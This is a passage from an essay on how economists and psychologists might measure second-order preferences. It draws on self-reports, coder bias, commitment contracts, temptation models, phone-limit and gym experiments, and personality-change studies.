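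Finally, some people have never wondered what they would like to prefer. The direction of the error depends on the format. If the interviewer asks such a person whether her desired attitude is different from her actual one, she will probably say "the same", and her gap will be zero. If she has to mark her desired attitude on a separate scale, she may mark it slightly differently, and the interviewer will record a small wish that she didn't have before.

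Offering "I've never thought about it" as an answer should help, but not everyone it applies to will choose it. Nielsen and Rigotti gave another 200 participants some gambles whose payments were written as complicated formulas containing unknown amounts. Only about half chose "I don't know". Most of the rest said they preferred one of the gambles, though it is hard to see how they could have known.

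### When someone else interprets the answer

Rating scales are easy to score, but many people would rather explain themselves. Someone then has to code these explanations by sorting them into categories such as "wants to lose this preference". Coders may be tempted to judge what the person really wants, and their own opinions can affect that judgment.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to think everyone's true self is good. Observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Since people disagree about what is good, they also disagree about other people's true selves.

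*Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of the three original studies with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from things the person had learned from society, or from neither. Of those who read about someone overcoming alcoholism, 65 per cent said the change came from the true self, compared with 35 per cent of those who read about someone becoming an alcoholic. Overall, participants credited the true self with more of the good changes than the bad ones, though the difference didn't appear in every story and went the other way in one about a boss.

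Politics had a similar effect. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much a change showed the person's true self emerging. Some changes, such as coming to support the environment after denying global warming, fitted liberal values, while others, such as becoming religious, fitted conservative values.

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
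| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect of politics was much larger than in the original study, while the general preference for good changes was smaller.

These participants were judging changes in behaviour, not coding interviews, but *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses evidence that moral judgements also affect what observers think a person values, which is close to what a coder has to decide. Suppose a religious man says that he is attracted to men and wishes he weren't. A conservative coder may record the wish as his real preference, while a liberal coder may put the wish down to pressure from his church and record the attraction instead. Each coder would be attributing to him the desire that the coder approves of, even though both read the same words.

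Most coders will share an opinion about smoking, which makes the error harder to notice. Imagine 100 smokers who wish they didn't enjoy cigarettes, and 100 non-smokers who wish they did, perhaps because all their friends smoke. If coders accept 90 of the first group's wishes as sincere but only 50 of the second group's, wanting to dislike cigarettes will look nearly twice as common as wanting to like them. Checking whether the coders agree wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all be making it.

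It would be safer for coders to use separate columns for what people say they want and what they say they would like to want, without deciding which is real. Researchers can also test their coders with pairs of answers in which the preference the speaker has and the one the speaker wants are swapped. A coder who accepts "I love smoking and wish I didn't" should also accept "I hate smoking and wish I loved it".

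Even a good coder can't classify some answers without a follow-up question. If Maria says "I know I shouldn't", she may mean that she wants to lose her taste for cigarettes, or only that she knows what other people think of smoking. A coder who disapproves of smoking will be inclined to interpret this as a wish to change. The interviewer could ask whether she would still want to change if nobody else ever found out.

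## Inferring the wanted preference from choices that limit later choices

If Maria says she would still want to change even if nobody ever found out, an interviewer has to take her word for it. She could give stronger evidence by handing her sister $100 on Sunday night and agreeing to get it back a week later only if she hasn't smoked. This is a commitment choice, a choice made now that removes or penalises a later option. Anna wouldn't make this deal, because she could only lose by it.

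We couldn't tell the two women apart from the shop's records, but we might be able to from the deal with the sister. By accepting a penalty for smoking next week, Maria seems to reveal that she expects to want a cigarette and doesn't want to act on that desire. If this inference is sound, a single choice can show a conflict between the two levels of preference, contrary to an assumption of the argument that second-order preferences can't be measured.

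### Choosing a menu before choosing from it

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives the standard model of such choices. It describes someone who picks a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian meal to a hamburger, but knows she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. She can avoid the temptation by going to a vegetarian restaurant, or go to one that serves hamburgers and resist. In this model, a menu is any set of options from which a person will later choose.

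A menu A is worth

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

to her, with both maxima taken over the options on A. The function u scores how good an option is when it is the only one on the menu, so that nothing can tempt her away from it. The function v scores how tempting an option is. At lunchtime she takes the option x with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between what she thought best in the morning and what she craves now. The last term is the v of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she takes it. If she takes something less tempting, the difference between the two v scores is what it costs her to resist.

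Suppose a salad has u = 5 and v = 1, and a slice of cake has u = 3 and v = 4. The salad alone is worth (5 + 1) − 1 = 5, and the cake alone is worth (3 + 4) − 4 = 3. If both are on the menu, the salad's total is 6 and the cake's is 7, so she gives in and takes the cake. The menu is then worth 7 − 4 = 3, the same as the cake alone, so having the salad there doesn't help her. She would give up as much as 2 to have the cake taken away.

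If the cake's v drops to 2, its total falls to 5, so she takes the salad, and the menu is worth 6 − 2 = 4. Resisting the cake lowers the menu's value to her by 1, so she would give up as much as 1 unit of value to remove a cake she isn't going to eat.

The amount she would pay stops rising once she gives in. If the cake's v is above 3, she eats it and loses the 2-point difference in u between salad and cake, however tempting the cake is. Someone who finds cake slightly too tempting to resist and someone who finds it far too tempting to resist would both pay 2, so an economist can't infer from the price how strong the temptation was.

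Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from four assumptions about how people rank menus. The distinctive one, Set Betweenness, says that a person who likes menu A at least as much as menu B ranks the combined menu no higher than A and no lower than B. This excludes some familiar attitudes. A person who doesn't know what she will feel like eating may rank the combined menu above both, and a person who would feel guilty about eating cake when salad was available may rank it below both. Gul and Pesendorfer also mention temptations that add up, so that a table of desserts is harder to resist than any single dessert. *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, a later article on the same kind of model, argues that Set Betweenness excludes plausible forms of temptation, including some that may matter in applications.

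Even when the formula fits, we can't tell from it what v is, because people can pay to remove an option either because they crave it or because it makes them feel bad about taking something else. Bernheim and colleagues used a formula of the same form for guilt, with v as a score for virtue. At the birthday party, a table with only cake was worth 10 to Maria, but a table with cake and fruit was worth 7. She would therefore pay up to 3 to have the fruit taken away, as long as asking for this didn't also make her feel guilty. An economist who took v to be temptation would wrongly conclude that fruit tempts Maria, when it actually makes her feel guilty about taking cake.

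### Paying to avoid a temptation one would have resisted

It is hard to find people who resist temptation through effort, because those who choose to remove the temptation never face it. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, addressed this by sometimes leaving the temptation in place even when people had asked to remove it.

An experiment at New York University used gossip as the temptation. Each of the 120 participants wrote down something incredible or strange that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope containing it in front of everyone and looked surprised. Participants then spent 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. Five times, without warning, they had to enter the last number they had seen, earning $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who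 read the story during the task was paid for only four of the five answers.

Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, the story for certain, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, the computer gave them the free choice however they had ranked it. The rest of the time, the higher they had ranked a menu, the more likely they were to get it, so they had a reason to rank honestly.

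Forty-three people, or 36 per cent, ranked no access to the story first, the free choice second and the story last, as would the diner who resists the cake with effort. Only 2.5 per cent ranked no access first and the other two menus equal, as would the diner who gives in. Toussaert also asked how many cents people would give up, or how many extra minutes of the task they would do, to get an option they had ranked higher. When a preference counted as strict only if people would give up money or time for it, the 36 per cent fell to 23 per cent. The 43 people offered an average of 14 cents to lose access to the story.

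Of these 43, the computer gave 27 the free choice anyway, and one of them read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who had a free choice. The amounts people offered also fit the idea that they were paying to avoid the effort of resisting. Among the 43, those who were curious about the story offered 20 cents to remove it, and those who weren't offered 7. People who thought there was some chance they would read it offered no more than people who thought it very unlikely. The groups are small, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

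An economist who looks only at what people end up doing would miss the effort they put into resisting temptation. Toussaert gives the example of a smoking ban in public places, which could help former smokers who would have stayed off cigarettes anyway, because they would no longer have to work at it.

The 43 come closer to having a second-order preference than people who expect to give in. They expected to leave the story alone either way, so they weren't paying to change what they would do. They may have been paying to avoid feeling tempted to read it. But they may also have thought the story would distract them from the numbers. Of the people with a free choice, 32 per cent answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 52 per cent of those without access, though the difference was only marginally significant once Toussaert allowed for how people had ranked the menus. Someone who shuts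 the window because traffic noise keeps her from working is not expressing a preference about her preferences, and some of the 43 may have avoided the story for the same reason.

### Limits on phones

A story in a laboratory is a mild temptation, and the participants could go home after two hours. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied a temptation that people carry with them, their phones. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily time limit for any app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override a limit they had reached.

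Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with access to limits spent 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) less on the six apps. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits.

For three weeks, Allcott and colleagues separately offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. When participants had to weigh this offer against a fixed payment, 24 per cent said they valued the offer more because they wanted to give themselves a reason to cut down.

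The economists estimate from these results that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the time people spend on the apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because in their model using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. The Hamilton Project (2026) presents the estimate next to a March 2026 court decision that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

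The limits people set are not entirely independent of what they said. The surveys asked participants for their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set limits to match, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect without this step. Some participants may have been following an answer they had just given. Still, letting a phone enforce a half-hour limit on Instagram for 12 weeks is harder than saying in a survey that half an hour would be ideal.

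### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

An experiment at a gym in the American Midwest raises a more serious doubt. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, gave 1,248 members a series of choices between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Someone who cares only about money and convenience should take the certain $80, since she keeps it however often she goes. Yet 64 per cent preferred the conditional $80 when it required at least 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required 12, and 32 per cent when it required 16.

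The researchers also offered contracts that paid the $80 only if members went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent took these. Nearly half of the people who took a contract to go more also took the opposite contract at the same threshold. For example, a member might choose to tie $80 to going at least 12 times and also to going at most 11 times. Only one of each participant's choices counted, picked at random, so nobody ended up with both contracts. Economists would normally conclude from the contracts to go more that many members wanted to make themselves exercise, but no single wish about exercise could explain choosing both.

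Misreading the questions doesn't fully explain the members' choices. Those who expected to make many visits thought they were likely to meet the target for more visits and unlikely to meet the one for fewer. When Carrera and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed a check on attention or understanding, take-up of the contracts for fewer visits fell only from 31 to 30 per cent.

They think that many people made errors in working out what a contract was worth to them. Errors don't cancel out when the answer is yes or no and few people have a real reason to say yes. Suppose 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of picking the wrong option. The share who take the contract is then

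0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

Only 4.5 of these 14 percentage points come from people who want it. An economist who counted contracts would find about three times the actual demand and would be wrong about two thirds of the people counted.

Errors can also explain why the same people took both contracts. If 60 of 100 members always choose the certain money and the other 40 toss a coin for each choice, about 20 will take the contract for more visits, 20 the contract for fewer, and 10 both. Someone who has taken one contract then has a 50 per cent chance of taking the other, compared with 20 per cent for the whole group, even though nobody wants either.

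A wish to please could have the same effect as the coin. Some people like to say yes to offers, feel they ought to, or assume researchers wouldn't offer them something useless. This differs slightly from the problem de Quidt and colleagues tried to bound, because no one could reasonably think the gym researchers hoped for both more visits and fewer.

Wanting a contract also had little to do with how much it helped. In the last part of the study, the researchers gave some members the 12-visit contract whether or not they had asked for it. It raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who hadn't. Of those who wanted it, 35 per cent missed the target and got nothing.

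### Asking for a price that can be too high or too low

Keeping only the people who took the contract for more visits and refused the one for fewer does not seem to be enough. When Carrera and colleagues tried this, those people did not place a higher value on changing their behaviour, according to a separate measure the researchers trust more.

That measure starts from rewards per visit. A member says how often she expects to go if the gym pays her, say, $2 or $3 a visit, and how much guaranteed money she would give up for each offer. Suppose she expects to go 8 times at $2 and 9 times at $3. The higher rate gives her an extra dollar for each of the 8 visits she would have made anyway. The ninth visit wasn't worth the trouble at $2 but is at $3, so she gains between nothing and a dollar from it, or about 50 cents. If she is happy with how often she goes, the higher rate should be worth about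 $8.50 more to her than the lower one.

If she would give up $10.50 more for it, the remaining $2 needs another explanation. Carrera and colleagues call this remainder the behaviour change premium, and interpret it as what she would pay to have a reason to go more often. The premium averaged $1.20 for each dollar added to the reward. Members expected each added dollar to lead to 0.67 more visits, so they valued each extra visit, beyond the money and the effort, at about $1.78.

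The price can be wrong in either direction, unlike the decision to take a contract. If half of the members overstate it by $3 and half understate it by $3, the average is still right, though each member's price is wrong. A third of the individual premiums were negative, which would mean that those members wanted to exercise less, but the researchers think most of these premiums were mistakes. The method can measure how much a gym's members want to change as a group, but we would learn little about Maria from her price alone.

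It doesn't remove every bias either. Members offered $18.30 on average for a reward of $1 a visit, from which they expected to earn $12.92. They may have offered some of the excess because they wanted to look like the kind of person who wants to exercise. If everyone overstates the price for that reason, the average will be too high. Carrera and colleagues therefore excluded the first dollar of the reward when they calculated the $1.20 average. Including it would have raised the average to $2.01.

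Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why their phone limits are less open to this criticism. First, people set and kept the limits repeatedly over 12 weeks, whereas the gym members made one decision about an unfamiliar contract. Second, people also put a price on an offer to be paid for using their phones less, a method much like the behaviour change premium, and those prices implied even larger self-control problems than the limits did. Third, people who used the limits more also tended to report more addiction and a stronger desire to cut down, whereas the gym study found few such links. A person who accepts a limit by mistake will probably remove it the first time it locks her out, so I expect fewer such mistakes to last 12 weeks.

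*How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, 2024), a study plan dated November 2024, addresses the question of method. It reports that take-up of commitment ranges from 11 to 93 per cent across more than 50 studies. Take-up tends to be highest when people rank menus and lowest when they name prices, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the method may not be the cause.

Suchy and Toussaert therefore planned to use several methods on the same people. Participants in a five-day challenge to eat less meat and fewer carbohydrates would consider seven versions of a website for ordering meals, which differed only in the kinds of meal they offered. They would rank the versions, put prices on them and choose between them in pairs, then do all of this again. Half of the participants would then order five meals from a version selected based on their answers. Participants can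 ask for more options as easily as for fewer, so they get no hint from the design that they ought to want limits. The researchers planned to compare the answers with random choices and with experts' forecasts.

The second round matters most for deciding what a commitment choice measures. If people's answers differed between methods but stayed the same across rounds, the methods would be measuring different things. If their answers to the same method changed between rounds, many of them might have no settled wish to be bound, much as the students Lichtenstein and Slovic tested had no settled ranking of some bets.

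### What kind of preference is u?

Even if there were no noise and Maria's deal with her sister reflected exactly what she wanted, we would know only that she ranks not smoking next week above smoking next week, at least when nothing tempts her. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, this ranking is her u, which ranks things to do or eat, not preferences.

Consider the earlier example of a smoker who changes her mind between midnight and eight in the morning. If she can predict the change at midnight, she has a reason to lock her cigarettes away, just as she might if she had a flatmate who stole them. This requires only a first-order preference about tomorrow and a forecast of what she will do. Economists since Robert Strotz in the 1950s have modelled commitment in this way, with one self trying to constrain a later one.

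Gul and Pesendorfer instead describe a person whose preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime, and who ranks menus with her cravings in mind. But they show that when she always gives in to temptation, she makes the same choices as a person in Strotz's model, so we can't tell from a locked drawer which description is right.

Their model does leave some room for a preference about preferences. If a pill lowered the cake's v from 4 to 1, the diner would now take the salad when both dishes were on the menu, and the menu would be worth 6 − 1 = 5 instead of 3. The pill is therefore worth 2 to her, the same as taking the cake away. So anyone who fits the model and would pay to remove a temptation would also pay to stop being tempted by it.

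She wants the pill only because the craving lowers the value of a menu with cake on it. If the menu has only salad, it is worth 5 whatever the cake's v, so the pill is worth nothing. Maria, on a walking holiday fifty miles from the nearest shop, might still pay to stop wanting a cigarette, because the craving is unpleasant or because she dislikes being someone who has it. The formula doesn't account for either reason.

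A commitment choice therefore fits a second-order volition better than a wish to lose a desire. Like the willpower tablet, the deal with her sister leaves Maria's craving as it was but makes her less likely to act on it. A student who gives her phone to a friend the night before an exam may be happy to love her phone. And u may represent a judgement of the kind Watson had in mind, that smoking isn't worth doing, without any view about desires. Stovall (2013), in *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences*, extends the model to someone who expects temptation but is also unsure what is "normatively best". She has to work out what she thinks of the options, which is different from deciding which desires to have.

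People can limit their later choices even when they don't fear giving in. *Conquering the inner couch potato* reports an experiment in which people could commit in advance to options that required effort or waiting. A model in which people try to maximise their motivation fitted their decisions better than one in which they expect their willpower to fail.

To find out which of these Maria has in mind, an economist could let her bid separately for a locked drawer and for the craving tablet, once for an ordinary week and once for the walking holiday. The drawer is useless on the holiday, so a high bid for the tablet there would suggest that she objects to the craving itself. The economist would still have to interview her to learn whether she dislikes the feeling or dislikes being a person who wants cigarettes.

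### The people who don't take the offer

Carrera and colleagues list the results of 33 earlier studies of commitment. Among contracts with penalties, the lowest take-up rate was 11 per cent, in an experiment by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman that offered smokers a contract to quit with their own money at stake. This does not show that the other 89 per cent were content to want cigarettes.

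Someone can want very much to change her preference and still see no need to bind herself, because she overestimates how easily she will manage it. If Maria is sure that she will stop in January anyway, a contract looks like a pointless risk. The gym members expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks without any reward, but went 7.2 times. The phone users who had neither limits nor payments underestimated their use by about 4 per cent, even though the researchers had just reminded them how much they used their phones.

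Some people who want to stop refuse a contract because they expect to fail even with it. Suppose stopping is worth $300 to Maria, and a contract would cost her $50 if she fails. If she thinks it would raise her chance of stopping from 10 to 20 per cent, she expects to gain 0.1 × $300 = $30 and lose 0.8 × $50 = $40, so she refuses. If she thought it would raise her chance to 60 per cent, she would expect to gain $150 and lose $20, so she would accept. Her choice changes with how well she expects the contract to work, even though stopping is worth the same to her in both cases.

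Her doubts would be reasonable. *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings account for people on low incomes, who chose both their savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Of those who signed up, 55 per cent defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set penalties too small to keep them to the plan.

The gym experiment produced direct evidence that self-knowledge can make people less likely to take a contract. Carrera and colleagues showed some members a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. These members became more realistic, and their behaviour change premium rose by $1.36, but they were 8 percentage points less likely to take a contract for more visits. Measuring the wish to change by counting contracts would therefore have suggested that the information weakened it.

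Uncertainty about the future has a similar effect, because a person who may fall ill or have to work late has good reason to keep her options open. About a third of Toussaert's participants ranked the free choice first, and some of them presumably wanted to see how dull the task was before deciding. People may therefore refuse a contract because they are content as they are, expect to change without it, doubt that anything would help, or are unsure of their future plans. To tell these reasons apart, an interviewer could ask people who refuse how likely they think they are to change without the contract, how much they think it would help, and whether they would accept one that was certain to work.

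## Testing whether choices move towards the wanted preference

People who refuse a commitment contract may still want to change, and some of them later do. Hirschman thought only such changes could make us certain that second-order preferences exist. He didn't say how to look for these changes, but a researcher can test for them by asking people which preferences they would like to have, then checking whether their choices move that way.

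### What each step rules out

Suppose a researcher wants to test Maria and several hundred other smokers. Before any of them has changed, the researcher asks whether they wish they preferred abstaining. The timing matters because people who have quit may say they had always wanted to. Asking beforehand also avoids the circularity in Hirschman's account of reflective change.

Next she records how much everyone smokes over several weeks. If she counted only one day, a party or a cold could skew the count, and the return to normal would then look like a change.

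Prices and information also have to stay the same, because Anna might quit over a price rise or a scan of her lungs. The researcher can't control cigarette prices, but she can choose smokers who face the same prices, and ask them at the start and the end what they believe about the risks. She then records their smoking several more times over the following year, because someone who stops for a week may only have a sore throat.

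Finally, she compares the smokers who wanted to lose their preference with others who smoked just as much and were content, because some people quit every year with or without that wish. In the invented town described earlier, 50 of the 500 conflicted smokers quit, as did 25 of the 500 contented ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 25 of the conflicted quitters would have quit even without the wish. Nobody can tell which 25, so the test can measure the wish's effect on the group but can't show whether it affected Maria.

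The groups are unlikely to be alike, though, because a researcher can't randomly assign the wish to change the way they can assign a discount. Maria may have more friends who have quit than Anna does, and those friends could explain both her wish and her quitting.

### Rules that people want their choices to follow

Researchers can get through most of these steps in an hour in a laboratory if they study a simpler wish than Maria's. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices between gambles to obey. For each rule, participants could either have a choice made for them according to the rule or make it themselves, and they could win money from the result.

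Participants then faced 33 choices between gambles, many of them known to lead people to break the rules. Afterwards they saw each conflict between a rule they picked and the choices they made. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Wanting one's choices to be transitive is a rather thin second-order preference. It concerns the pattern of a person's preferences, not their content, so Maria could satisfy it by ranking smoking first, second or last.

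On average, about 85 per cent of participants picked each rule, but picking a rule did not help them follow it. They broke rules they had picked 30 per cent of the time and rules they had not picked 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People might have picked the rules to please the researchers or to save themselves a decision. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to choose C over A. Only about 11 per cent picked the opposites. A later online experiment with 500 people used one rule, independence, and its opposite. Independence requires someone who prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when there is a chance that whichever one she picks will be replaced by the same third gamble.

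The table shows what participants did about the conflicts, in per cent.

| Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, six usual rules (468) | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Laboratory, their opposites (124) | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Online, independence (471) | 31 | 24 | 40 | 5 |
| Online, its opposite (216) | 31 | 22 | 41 | 6 |

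In the laboratory, participants changed their choices to fit the rules they wanted far more often than they dropped the rules. The result was clearest for transitivity, where participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 66 per cent of conflicts and never changed them to fit the opposite rule.

The online results are much less encouraging, because people were just as ready to change their choices to fit a silly rule as a sensible one. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to less attentive participants, but the difference between independence and its opposite was not statistically significant in the laboratory either. Less reflective online participants also moved towards independence more often than reflective ones. Those with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit the rule in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped it in 17 per cent, while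 those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent and dropped the rule in 30 per cent.

The experiment also lacks the last step of the test. Only people who had picked a rule got the chance to revise choices that broke it, so we don't know how often people who hadn't picked the rule would have changed their choices to follow it anyway.

### Choosing again after seeing a conflict

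Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students imaginary choices about investing for retirement. The same investments came up several times in different forms, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the combined odds. If a student made different choices in two forms of the same problem, the researchers showed her both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. If she thought they should match, she could change either one. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

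The returning students made their choices consistent in 46.0 per cent of conflicts. They were also asked to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed, and changed those only 1.9 per cent of the time, so being asked to reconsider did not by itself make many students change their answers. Students were inconsistent in 22.4 per cent of possible cases at the start and 8.4 per cent by the end of the second session.

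One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. These students may have expected to regret a loss more after passing up a safe option, and may have seen no mistake in allowing for that. This is some evidence that students were not simply correcting every inconsistency the researchers pointed out.

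When students revised a choice, they moved somewhat more often towards the riskier option. Their final choices also matched across the two sessions slightly more often than their first choices had (72.2 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent). This suggests they were getting slightly closer to a settled view.

The students' reasons for revising their choices are more of a problem for the test. In 45.7 per cent of revisions, students said they had made a mistake when they first chose. In another 38.4 per cent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The first kind of revision corrects an error, but Maria has no such error to correct, because she buys exactly the cigarettes she means to buy. The second kind is closer to the reflective change Hirschman described, but the interview seems to have caused it. Nobody asked the students beforehand what they would like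 to prefer, so we can't tell whether they moved towards a preference they already wanted to have.

### People who want a different personality

Wishes to change one's personality are closer to Maria's. Someone who wants to be more outgoing often wants to enjoy company more, which is a wish about her own desires. But she may only want to behave differently. Others may want a trait for what it would bring them, as when a student wants to be more conscientious to get better marks.

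In *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), the psychologists Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley ran two 16-week experiments with students, 135 in one and 151 in the other according to Jarrett's *You can change your personality at will* (2015). The students said at the start how they would like to change, then rated their own traits every week. Those who wanted more of a trait tended to gain more of it than the others. In the second experiment, the students also reported specific things they had done, and this behaviour changed in the same direction.

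The changes were small. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) pools 12 studies of 2,238 people from its researchers' own laboratories. Over 16 weeks, people with a strong wish to become more extraverted or more emotionally stable gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than people with an average wish, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 56th percentile. For agreeableness and openness, the difference was about 0.05, enough to reach roughly the 52nd percentile.

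Most longer studies haven't found even this. *You can't always get what you want* (Lücke, Quintus and colleagues) followed 382 German adults for two years and found no consistent link between how people wanted to change and how they actually changed. It also cites several studies lasting about a year with similar results. In some of these, people who wanted more of a trait ended up with less of it.

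Lücke and colleagues suggest that the timing could explain the disagreement, since the shorter studies asked about personality every week and the longer ones only a few times. One possibility is that the wish to change produces a small gain that fades within a year. Another is that a weekly questionnaire reminds people of what they said they wanted, so that the gain would last only while the questionnaires continued.

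Another experiment suggests that acting on a wish to change matters more than having the wish. Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018), in *You Have to Follow Through*, had 377 students choose traits to work on for 15 weeks. Each week the students accepted a few small tasks, such as introducing themselves to someone new, and later reported how often they had done them. Choosing to work on extraversion did not predict becoming more extraverted once the researchers allowed for the number of tasks completed. Students who completed two extraversion tasks a week could expect to gain about 0.17 standard deviations over the term, and those who completed none to become slightly less extraverted. However, students who completed more tasks meant to increase openness gained less of it.

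If the tasks cause the change, people might change without wanting to. Hudson tested this in a study described in SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation*. More than 400 students chose a trait to work on, but a random half unknowingly received tasks for a different trait. Students who did more of the tasks for conscientiousness became more conscientious, whether or not they had chosen that trait. The tasks for emotional stability helped only the students who had chosen it, and were useless or even harmful for the rest.

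This is the best comparison in any of these studies because students with and without the wish did the same tasks. It also means that how much we can learn from a change depends on what changes. If a student becomes tidier over a term of tidying her desk, we learn little about whether she wanted to be a tidy person, but if she becomes calmer after a term of keeping a journal, it is more likely that she wanted to be calmer.

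### What the test implies about smokers

Many smokers share the wish to quit, and quitting is easy to define. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 68% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, about 53% had tried within the past year, and about 9% had succeeded.

On a strict reading of Hirschman's criterion, we can be certain that someone has a second-order preference about smoking only if she quits. We could then be certain about at most 9 of the 68, and would have to begin doubting the other 59. On a lenient reading, the 9 show that people can have such preferences, so all 68 may have one. An intermediate reading would also count attempts, since someone who goes without cigarettes for two days has changed what she chooses, and this would raise the number from 9 to about 53.

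The strict count also depends on how long the researcher watches. If 9 per cent of the remaining smokers quit each year and none relapsed, the share who had quit after ten years would be

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Of every 100 people, 9 would pass the test in a one-year study and 61 would pass in a ten-year study, even though their wishes at the start were the same in both.

Neither reading is a proper test, because the figures include no comparison group. If wanting to quit made no difference, about 68 per cent of the 9 quitters, or 6 people, would still have wanted to quit. We would need to compare the success rates of smokers who wanted to quit and smokers who didn't. Also, wanting to quit is a preference about what to do, so some of the 68 may have no second-order preference.

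### Recognising a deliberate change from choices alone

All these tests rely on asking people what they want, and people may answer carelessly or say what sounds respectable. It would help if an economist could recognise a deliberate change of preference from people's choices alone. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Changes* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2023) takes up this problem formally. It cites work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who explain people's preferences by which properties of the options matter to them. On their view, a preference changes when different properties start to matter.

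Suppose that in March Maria chooses purely by what she enjoys, and by June she also cares about her lungs. On this approach, an economist would expect her to change her choice wherever one option is much worse for her lungs than the other. She might take gum instead of a cigarette, and sit in the café instead of the smoky bar next door. But if she preferred mint gum to lemon in March, she should still prefer it in June, because the two are equally harmless. If she switched to lemon as well, something else must have changed.

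The order of the changes matters too. If Maria adopted the new standard because she would rather judge things that way, and she could still go back to the old one, she has no reason to do so in September. Someone who switches back and forth looks more like Hirschman's shopper choosing between apples and pears.

An economist would need several different choices at each date, at least three dates, and a list of which options share which properties.

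Even with such data, the pattern would not prove that the change was deliberate. Maria could make the same changes in June because she learned from a scan what smoke was doing to her lungs, even if she had no wish to change her preferences, so the economist would also have to know what she believed. A lasting change of taste wouldn't reverse in September either. A smoker who relapses would not fit the pattern, even if she wanted to change as much as anyone who succeeded.

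### Other reasons why choices move

Students who have said that they want to be outgoing may start to describe themselves that way to be consistent. The pairs of choices that already agreed in the retirement study don't fully rule out this pressure, since a person whose choices agree has nothing to be embarrassed about. The opposite rules are a better control because they put people in conflict over a rule with little appeal. Jarrett considers the reliance on students' own ratings the most serious weakness of Hudson and Fraley's work. Researchers could also ask friends to rate the students' personalities, and could use a breath test to check what smokers report.

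Tired people tend to leave things as they are. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31 per cent of conflicts alone the first time they faced a conflict for a given rule and 40 per cent the last time, though the difference could have been due to chance. In a version where making one's own choice cost a dollar, people faced more conflicts, and they left 33 per cent alone the first time and 65 per cent the last. Researchers can ask the questions in random order so that fatigue affects them all equally, or ask fewer questions.

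People tire of longer studies and drop out. Of the 377 students who did weekly tasks, only 115 gave answers in the fifteenth round, and the more conscientious ones stayed longer. If students whose choices weren't moving towards the preference they wanted were more likely to leave, the results from those who remained would overstate the effect of wanting it. A cautious researcher could count everyone who leaves as unchanged.

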